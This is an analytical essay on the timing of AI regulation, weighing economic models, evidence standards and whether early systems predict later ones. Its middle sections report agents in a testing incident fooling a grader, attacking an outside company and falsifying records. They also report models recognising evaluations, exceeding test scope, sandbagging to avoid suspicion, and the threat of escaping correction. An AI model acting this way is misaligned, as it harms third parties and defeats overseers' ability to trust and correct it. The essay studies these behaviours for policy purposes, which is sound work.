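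Two observations changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which, by his account, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet. These observations are much closer to the evidence that Bieger and colleagues wanted than to a theoretical argument.

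However, the condition concerns only one use of the extra time. Even if researchers could have learned little from the models of 2023, governments could have spent a pause developing devices to check how companies use their chips, hiring staff for a regulator or negotiating with China. None of that requires a powerful model to study, and some of it takes years. Amodei's reasoning is therefore a better guide to when alignment research is useful than to when governments should begin to prepare.

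The condition is also vague. Amodei gives no measurement that would have shown in advance when the models had become worth slowing down for, so another executive could look at the same models and say it was still too early. AI companies have a commercial reason to reach that conclusion. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and Anthropic has committed to this on its own. They could judge whether the condition holds without relying on a chief executive's opinion, but nobody can be sure that today's models are a good guide to later ones.

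### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty of choosing when to regulate a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they cannot foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

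One of his examples is the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The dust was a nuisance that people could do something about. But nobody could have predicted the car's larger effects on society with enough confidence to justify strict controls. By the time those effects were obvious, cities had grown up around the car.

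Goertzel and Pitt made an extreme version of this argument, in which there is never a good time to ban AGI. They imagined an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AI is near. Before that moment, they argued, a government cannot tell which software to ban. Afterward, the benefits are so obvious that some countries will refuse to give them up, and international negotiations are too slow to keep pace with the technology.

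However, a ban is the hardest case. Officials can limit compute without having to tell an ordinary chatbot from an early AGI, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it could still have a leading model withdrawn within days. So there may be a period when people know enough to regulate AI and are still able to, though an intelligence explosion could make it short. The explosion in the growth model's worked example takes 17 months, whereas cars took decades to become entrenched.

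In The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora’s Brain Be Regulated?*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno sees the dilemma as a reason to act before the singularity. Regulators can usually recall a dangerous product, but Moreno writes that once the singularity has arrived, "a recall may be beside the point". He suggests that companies should have to assess the implications before taking critical steps, as drug companies undergo review before starting a clinical trial.

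Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to reverse and whose mistakes show quickly, rather than always acting early or always waiting. By this standard, a waiting period that an agency can lengthen or shorten is much better than releasing a model's weights, which cannot be undone. Rules can also become entrenched, as American nuclear regulation did, and a treaty that banned whole lines of research might be just as hard to undo.

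### Two economic models of learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might be harmful. In the model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, the damage is proportional to how powerful the technology has become, and some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back.

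In the model, no news is good news. The probability μ that a disaster will ever come falls for as long as none has happened:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one is coming. In their example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.05 a year. The equation then puts μ at about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

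A sector should switch once its yearly gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it in a disaster. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and the rest follow, slowly at first and then faster. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors could not switch back. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, all sectors should have switched after about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, this takes almost 60 years.

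Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a better technology should spread more slowly. The damage grows with the technology's power, and when future benefits are growing quickly, a short delay at the start loses only a small part of the total. Companies that bear only some of the damage will switch too soon. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with taxes, or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people know more.

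Acemoglu and Lensman, like Bieger and colleagues, recommend waiting in order to learn, but they want society to delay using the technology, while Bieger and colleagues want it to delay restricting the research.

The model is also a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate whatever anyone does, so it cannot be used to compare fast and slow research. It requires the technology's growth to stay below 4% a year, the rate at which people discount the future, and an explosion would far exceed that. Most importantly, people in the model learn about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

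In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this last assumption "lab learning" and models the alternative, in which people discover harm only by using the technology. The more widely people use AI in the first of the model's two periods, the more likely they are to find out before the second whether it is harmful.

Some invented values show how this changes the result. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and a harmful AI also does damage of 4. There is a 30% chance that AI is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Using AI everywhere in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But people then know whether AI is harmful, and they continue only in the 70% of cases where it is harmless, which is worth 0.63. The total gain is 0.43, so it makes sense to adopt AI quickly even though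 the first period is expected to do more harm than good.

If people cannot stop using AI after they discover the harm, the same parameter values imply that they should instead not adopt it at all. If the chance of harm is 20%, they should start with about 70% of possible uses, compared with all of them when adoption is reversible. Gans accepts that irreversibility is a reason for caution, and mainly argues that the case for delay depends on how people learn.

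Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and then respond to. If the first period might end in a loss of control over AI, there may be no second period to apply what was learned. The argument for learning by doing is therefore good for most uses of AI, but weak for the use that could start an intelligence explosion.

### Learning without full deployment

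Neither kind of learning covers every danger. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can often recognise possible misuses before a technology is widespread. This is plausible for a model's ability to write malicious software, which a laboratory can test, but less so for the effect of chatbots on children, which may show only after millions of children have used them.

An intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, so selling a model to the public would reveal little about how it behaves when it helps design its successor. Having the model do that work would reveal much more, but would also be the dangerous step. Companies could instead start with small experiments, such as letting a new model work on one part of AI research with outside evaluators present. Acemoglu and Lensman mention trials in a few sectors as a subject for future work, and note that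 early use might also raise the risk.

Under a legal waiting period, researchers could test a model for 60 to 90 days before the company used it to build the next one. The restriction would give them time to observe the model, and a longer wait would give them more. Acemoglu and Lensman's idea of keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors leads to a similar rule, under which AI research would be one of the last sectors to adopt the newest models.

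Testing can also cause harm, as the Hugging Face incident showed. People learned a great deal without any public release, but the experiment involved another company's systems.

### How reliable a warning would have to be

A government that waits relies on a warning arriving before the harm. An example with invented numbers shows how reliable the warning must be. Acting now costs 1 and certainly prevents the harm. If the government waits, there is a 10% chance of a harm of 100. When harm is coming, a usable warning arrives in time with probability q, and the government then prevents the harm at a cost of 1. When no harm is coming, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm, which leads the government to spend 1 for nothing.

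The expected cost of waiting is

0.1 × [q + 100(1 − q)] + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 10.09 − 9.9q

Waiting is better than acting now only if q is above about 92%. At a q of 50%, the loss from waiting is about five times the loss from acting. Removing the false alarms lowers the 92% threshold only to 91%.

A warning that is 92% reliable is hard to get because signs of danger have to appear, observers have to notice them, officials have to believe the observers, and enough time has to remain to act. If each of these has an independent 95% chance, the chance of all four is 81%. To reach 92%, each would need a chance of about 98%. Having enough time may be the least likely of the four. For example, if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act only after a warning, the warning would have to come at least 18 months before the harm for most of the Act's measures to apply in time.

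The required reliability changes greatly with the assumptions. Each row of the table changes only what it mentions.

| Assumption | Chance of a usable warning needed for waiting to be better |
|---|---|
| Original example | 92% |
| The harm is 1,000 | 99% |
| The harm is 10 | 10% |
| The probability of harm is 1% | 10% |
| Acting costs 5, whether early, late or after a false alarm | 57% |
| Responding to a real warning costs 10 | Waiting is worse even with a certain warning |
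| Acting now prevents the harm only half the time | 41% |
| Acting now works half the time, and the government also responds to later warnings | 81% |

People who want to wait can fairly object that the original example assumes early rules work, since their main claim is that such rules would target the wrong thing. If acting now succeeds only half the time, the reliability waiting needs to be the better choice falls sharply, to 41%. But that figure assumes that a government that acts early will ignore later warnings. If it responds to them, waiting must be 81% reliable. An imperfect early rule may therefore still be worthwhile if it imposes little burden and does not prevent a better one later.

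The row in which a late response costs 10 represents the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Once companies have built their businesses around automated research, stopping it may cost far more than limiting it at the start would have.

The example treats acting as a single, all-or-nothing choice, although a government could begin with a short waiting period and lengthen it. It also ignores competitors abroad, and it leaves out that the choice may change the chance of a warning. Slower development gives researchers longer to study each model, while a halt leaves them with fewer new models to study. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the example can show which assumptions matter but not whether waiting is right.

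### What delay would cost

The single figure for the harm caused by acting must also include the benefits people lose while AI is held back. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Carlsmith's comparison for a year's delay also applies to a waiting period. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, and a 60-day waiting period delayed this by 126 days, as Gould and Bostock estimate for superintelligence. About 10 million people, roughly 0.13% of the world's population, would then die who would otherwise have lived longer. To save as many lives, counting only people alive today, the waiting period would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 0.13 percentage points.

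Whether 10 million is realistic depends on how soon medicine would benefit. Clinical trials and hospitals might still take years to turn a discovery into a treatment, but that lag would not reduce the loss if every step simply happened 126 days later. The loss would be smaller if existing models could already do much of the medical work, because people could keep using those models under either a waiting period or a research compute cap.

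Regulation can also unintentionally discourage useful work. Gans cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. Gans also argues that there is already solid evidence for AI's benefits, such as productivity gains among less experienced workers, while many of the harms remain uncertain. But this comparison favours effects that are easy to measure early, because companies see productivity gains within weeks, while evidence of a rare catastrophe may not exist until it happens.

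If acting early caused a loss of 5 in the decision example, a warning would need to be only 57% reliable for waiting to be the better choice. If the loss were more than about 11, waiting would be better even without a warning. People who agree about the danger of AI may disagree about waiting because they expect different benefits from AI. A two-year pause would also lose several times as much benefit as a 60-day wait, which is a reason to treat the proposals separately.

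### The dispute over evidence-based policy

People disagree in the same way about how much evidence governments should have before they regulate AI. This debate became prominent in 2024 during the fight over SB-1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of risk, because a major law passed without a clear understanding of the danger may do more harm than good. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also object that no solid evidence supports the compute thresholds in existing rules.

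They expect much more powerful and risky models in the near future and call for an early-warning system as soon as possible, with laboratory tests before release and monitoring afterwards. They propose a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to a policy response. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear could then agree on what to do if it does.

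Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17 authors, is more sceptical in *AI Snake Oil*, his 2024 book with Sayash Kapoor. They argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from AGI "is not meaningful", because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to avoid commitments that rest on speculative estimates. Their objection applies to the decision example above, where the 10% chance of harm is invented. But a government that refuses to estimate the probability still has to choose whether to act, and if it waits, it behaves as if the probability were low or a warning likely.

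Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but they think demanding too much of it before acting makes it harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Observing early systems does little to help regulators if only the company sees the results. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many take money from the industry.

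Critics of waiting have another reason for suspicion, because tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation long after the danger was clear. Casper and colleagues also point out that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to companies. The article later added a note that some authors had other affiliations, without listing them. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not show that the article's argument is wrong.

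Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it, for instance by making them register models, report incidents or document their use of compute. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with a process rule, because the rule produces the missing evidence. A badly chosen compute threshold could do serious harm in a substantive rule, but in a process rule it would at worst make some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

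They list 15 process rules that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which risks matter. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and the United States had fully adopted one by setting up a government institute for AI safety. In the decision example, such rules would raise the chance of a usable warning. Raising that chance from 50% to 80% would be worth almost three times the cost of acting early to a government that is going to wait anyway.

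The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency, incident reports and perhaps a register of capable models, but in 2024 they said that several details needed further study first. In a Stanford HAI interview, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it does not paralyse governments. He also acknowledged that calls for evidence had been used to obstruct regulation.

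The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act before the evidence is strong may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, while those that wait may leave society exposed. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but here the risk of waiting is that harm may occur before the evidence arrives, even if the technology is still easy to change. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) still describes AI capabilities as advancing faster than the evidence of their effects.

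Neither side's principle settles whether to slow AI development. Casper and colleagues argue for process rules, so their argument does not directly justify a research compute cap or a waiting period, which are both substantive rules. Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard of evidence to highly committal policy, so they do not rule out either measure. By their reasoning, a 60-day wait that an agency can shorten should need less evidence than a treaty that bans a field of research, because it commits a government to much less. Requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, and how long each generation of models takes to build, would need even less evidence.

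## Whether early systems reveal how later ones will behave

Governments that wait so they can observe early AI systems benefit only if what they learn applies to later ones. The early systems have to resemble the later ones in whatever makes the later ones dangerous, behave in tests as they do in use, and show their faults while people can still correct them. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. The chatbots of 2023, for instance, showed their faults early enough for people to correct them but did not resemble today's agents.

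### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 7 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack practice software. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. The test's designers had not realised that some of the tasks were impossible.

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. They organised projects to fool the program that scored their work, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents joined despite recognising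 that the attack was outside their assigned task.

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the motive. Some agents also risked failing their own task by joining experiments, because the results would help the others. Tests of one agent at a time could not have shown this cooperation.

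The agents had also misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce answers that the scoring program would accept, but they did not submit those answers because they expected the program to read their records and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. Much of the week's activity, including the agents' attempts to alter their own records, came from this misunderstanding.

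All this is useful knowledge about how groups of agents behave, and nobody could have learned it from theory alone. But the investigation also shows that observation has become hard. The three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record. The changes the investigators saw were all small, but more capable agents might make the record much less trustworthy.

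The investigation gave a clearer account of what the agents did than of why their training had produced such agents, and it did not cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, to remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changes. Predicting how later models will behave requires knowing the cause. If a common training method was responsible, the next model will probably have the same fault, but if the fault was peculiar to one model, the next may not have it.

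According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. A regulator who observed only products on sale would have missed most of what happened.

METR published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the period it studied. Its president discussed the incident before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). That is fast for a public inquiry, but in the growth model's worked example, software quality doubles every two weeks by the end of the explosion. At that rate, it would double about three times before such a report appeared.

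### A trait that grew during training

Reinforcement learning often relies on an automated grader that scores a model's answers. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both lead to the same answers whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want, so ordinary tests can't show which one the model learned.

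To separate them, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about the grader. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

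Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

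The late version was about as honest as it predicted the grader wanted it to be. Someone who had studied only the early version would have found a weak tendency and might have stopped worrying about it. In this case, observers had to compare several versions of the model to see how the tendency changed, which regulators cannot do if they see only finished models.

There is good reason to trust the method, because it also identified the right authority in models the researchers had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. But the results cover only programming tasks, and the trend was stronger on some than on others. They also come from one training run, whereas a regulator would want to use one generation of models to predict how the next will behave. Højmark and colleagues expect the trait to increase in future models because companies are greatly expanding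 reinforcement learning.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI was using during the Hugging Face incident, had shown related behaviour in earlier tests. Højmark and colleagues note that METR detected more cheating in it before its release than in any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. However, a single agent's cheating rate is weak evidence of what hundreds of agents will do together.

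### Tests that models recognise

A test shows how a model behaves in ordinary use only if the model would behave the same way when not being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

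Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that the fault would show in one in five tests if the model took them for real work. If the model never suspected a test, a hundred clean results would practically rule out the fault. If it suspects 96% of the tests and behaves well in those, only about four of the hundred can reveal the fault. A faulty model would pass all four 41% of the time, so the clean results reduce the probability of a fault only from 10% to about 4%. Getting it below 1% would take about 275 tests, all clean.

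Real tests may be more informative than this, because a model may consider that it is being tested without being sure, and may behave normally even when suspicious. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to find out how often such suspicion affects behaviour. Investigators examined the model's internal states during behavioural audits, and a judge scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. The judge found some influence in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse.

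A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, or it may take more risks because it thinks nothing is real. AISI saw such risk-taking in July 2026, when it tested the hacking abilities of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

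In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. Good behaviour under the same suspicion deserves less weight, because the model may have behaved well only for the test.

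Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, which would mean that people saw a fault and corrected it, as advocates of observation hope. Or they may be more aware of being tested, in which case the fault may still be there and be harder to see.

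Even open misbehaviour in a test can go unnoticed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company discovered in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The evidence had been in its records for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training, and found no others as serious.

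A model's written reasoning helps monitors, but it doesn't always show what influenced the model. Højmark and colleagues cite a check of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training. The check found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where grading appeared in neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning. Tools that read internal activity may therefore reveal some of what tests and transcripts don't.

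### Models that are safe because they are weak

Companies already use earlier systems to argue that later ones are safe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely in the company's current models, partly on the basis of its experience with previous ones. The report acknowledged that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

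Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

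It is hard to predict from a year without a catastrophe whether later models will be safe, because the current model could be safe for either of two reasons. Its training may have given it good aims, in which case a similar method might work for the next model. Or it may have been unable to do much harm, and the next model loses that protection as soon as it becomes more capable.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so some of the reviewers' doubts might be resolved if evaluators could examine the models and training themselves. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

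METR had much more access for another review, which considered the danger from automated AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. An early-warning threshold is much less useful if experts are still unsure after four months whether models have crossed it.

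### Whether the most dangerous system would be a new case

The optimistic view is that AI improves gradually enough for people to learn from each generation. Developers find a fault, correct it and check the correction on the next model, which is only somewhat more capable. Bieger and colleagues relied on this gradual improvement when they argued that no system would go from harmless to threatening humanity in a single step. Carlsmith adds the condition that people have enough time at every stage to make the next one safe. Automated alignment researchers could help, but even they would need time.

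The opposing argument is that the most important change, even if it comes gradually, is a system becoming able to escape human correction. As long as people can retrain a system or switch it off, it has a reason to behave well whatever its aims are. Once it can escape correction, that reason disappears. Every earlier system was still under human control when people studied it, so none of them can show how a system will behave after this change. If it behaves badly then, people cannot correct it and try again.

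Højmark and colleagues describe a specific version of this danger, in which a model pleases graders only to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. It would have no reason to continue once the graders could no longer affect that aim. Until then, it could score as well as a model that wanted what its developers wanted.

This argument shows that good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of how a system would behave once it could escape correction, but not that the system would misbehave. It also treats escape as all or nothing, although a system might escape from a test environment long before it could resist a determined effort to shut it down. The agents in the Hugging Face incident got out of their test environment and falsified some records, and people could still study them afterwards. Partial escapes like this are intermediate cases, which the pessimistic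 argument rules out.

Intermediate cases help only if they stay small enough for people to survive, and if people then act on them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

The number of intermediate cases also depends on how much each generation improves on the last. The worked example involves nine doublings of software quality. Researchers can study nine models if each brings one doubling, but only three if each brings three doublings and is therefore eight times as good as the one before. A waiting period could therefore make learning harder if companies responded by making bigger jumps between models. Limiting the size of each jump would prevent this, provided regulators could measure it.

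Gradual improvement in test results can also hide an approaching sudden change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this point about tests of whether AI can help people create biological weapons. Each new model does slightly better, and each time Anthropic decides that it has not reached the next danger threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the latest decision but doubts that this method will identify in advance the model that overcomes the remaining obstacles.

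### Results that could settle part of the dispute

Researchers could test whether lessons from early systems carry over to later ones by writing down predictions about the next generation of models before anyone trains it, such as how often the new model will cheat, which corrections will still work and how it will behave in groups. If these predictions came true over several generations, including some with large gains in ability, the case for learning from early systems would be much stronger. It would be weaker if new models kept showing serious faults that nothing in earlier models had suggested.

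In one recent case, early systems revealed the direction of change but not its speed. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how AI systems were likely to become harder to oversee. By December, AISI had tested new models for the properties that allow them to be monitored. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A regulator who had planned around the May forecast would have had less time than expected.

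A more direct experiment would train a model to believe that people can no longer correct it. Højmark and colleagues used training to change beliefs because a capable model might recognise a statement in its instructions as a test, and they suggest using the method to study other traits that test awareness obscures. If models behaved the same whether or not they believed people could correct them, even as they became more capable, the pessimistic argument would be much weaker. If this belief affected behaviour more with each generation, as beliefs about the grader did over the course of o3's training, good behaviour under supervision would be a poor reason to trust a later system.

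A pessimist can object that an implanted belief is not a real opportunity and that a cleverer model might realise the belief is false. The researchers found no clear signs that their models doubted it, but those models were much weaker than the ones in dispute. No experiment on a controllable system can fully reproduce an uncontrollable one. Favourable results would therefore reduce the uncertainty without removing it, while one clear failure could justify a halt.

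Governments could partly avoid the problem by basing restrictions on what a system can do, without first predicting what it would choose to do. Ability is usually easier to test than intention, but a model can hide its ability. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

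## Measuring how close an intelligence explosion is

How close an intelligence explosion is depends on how developers use their models as well as on what the models can do, so a regulator needs more than tests of ability to measure it. A model that could do most AI research barely affects the pace of progress if its developer only sells it to customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes 14 measures of what happens inside AI companies, from test scores and staff surveys to records of how researchers spend their time. Each can mislead on its own, so the paper recommends using several together. The table groups the most relevant measures under four things a regulator would want to know.

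| What to measure | How | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Records of AI agents' work, software that tracks researchers' time, staff surveys | Companies | AI may do many tasks of little value |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | Compute needed to reach a fixed test score, compared from year to year | Companies, though outsiders can make estimates | Larger training runs or better data can look like better algorithms |
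| Split of spending | Compute as a percentage of research spending, and how companies divide that compute | Company accounts and data-centre records | Chip prices or one large training run can change the figures |
| Bottlenecks | Tasks that still need people, waiting times for experiments and training runs | Companies | Removing the last bottleneck may hardly change the figures |

If a company needs half as much compute as last year for the same score, its efficiency has doubled. But in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pretraining, and the size of an efficiency gain can vary with the scale of the training run. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company that only trained larger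 models could therefore appear to be finding better algorithms.

Spending figures are easier to collect because companies already keep them for their accounts. As people hand over work to AI, compute should make up a growing share of research spending. But that share can also grow because compute becomes more expensive. If a company spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else, compute's share is 80%. If a shortage then doubles the price of compute and the company buys the same amount, the share rises to 89% without any new automation.

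It would be more useful to know how companies divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running automated researchers. In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this, because it would improve estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Without these records, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that companies always used the same proportion of their compute for research.

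Bottlenecks are the hardest to interpret. Suppose AI does some research tasks instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. If AI's share of the original work rises from 10% to 15%, research becomes about 6% faster. If it rises from 90% to 95%, research becomes twice as fast. A regulator who watched only the share would see the same five-point rise in both cases. The number of researchers is no better a guide, because companies may hire more people while a few essential tasks still need people.

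Deciding what to try next may be one of the last of these tasks. Anthropic examined 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of the company's AI, Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. This doesn't mean that the models had better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. But the increase is relevant to how long the bottleneck will last.

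Most of the 14 measures are lagging indicators, which record automation that has already happened. Test scores can give an earlier warning, but it is hard to tell from them how much a model will help in real research.

### Why the share of code is a weak measure of speed

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own systems, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. One guess, from a post on Redwood Research's blog, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

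In July, METR (2026) calculated how much the eightfold increase in code would raise researchers' productivity. If each new line were as valuable as the old ones and researchers had spent half their time on code, a standard economic formula implies that they would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

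Higher productivity does not speed up AI progress proportionally, because progress also depends on compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more productive researchers would have to become for AI to double the pace of progress. Capabilities depend on algorithms and training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, research labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the necessary increase is now about tenfold.

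Other estimates are very different. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold speed-up of researchers would double the pace of progress. The piece also discusses an estimate by Anthropic that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times as large as the company had observed, which implies a speed-up of roughly 40 times. Depending on which estimate is right, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in a March 2026 survey could mean that AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress or had made only a modest difference.

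The survey answers may also be wrong. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. METR runs its own surveys and considers them "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence.

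### What the companies report

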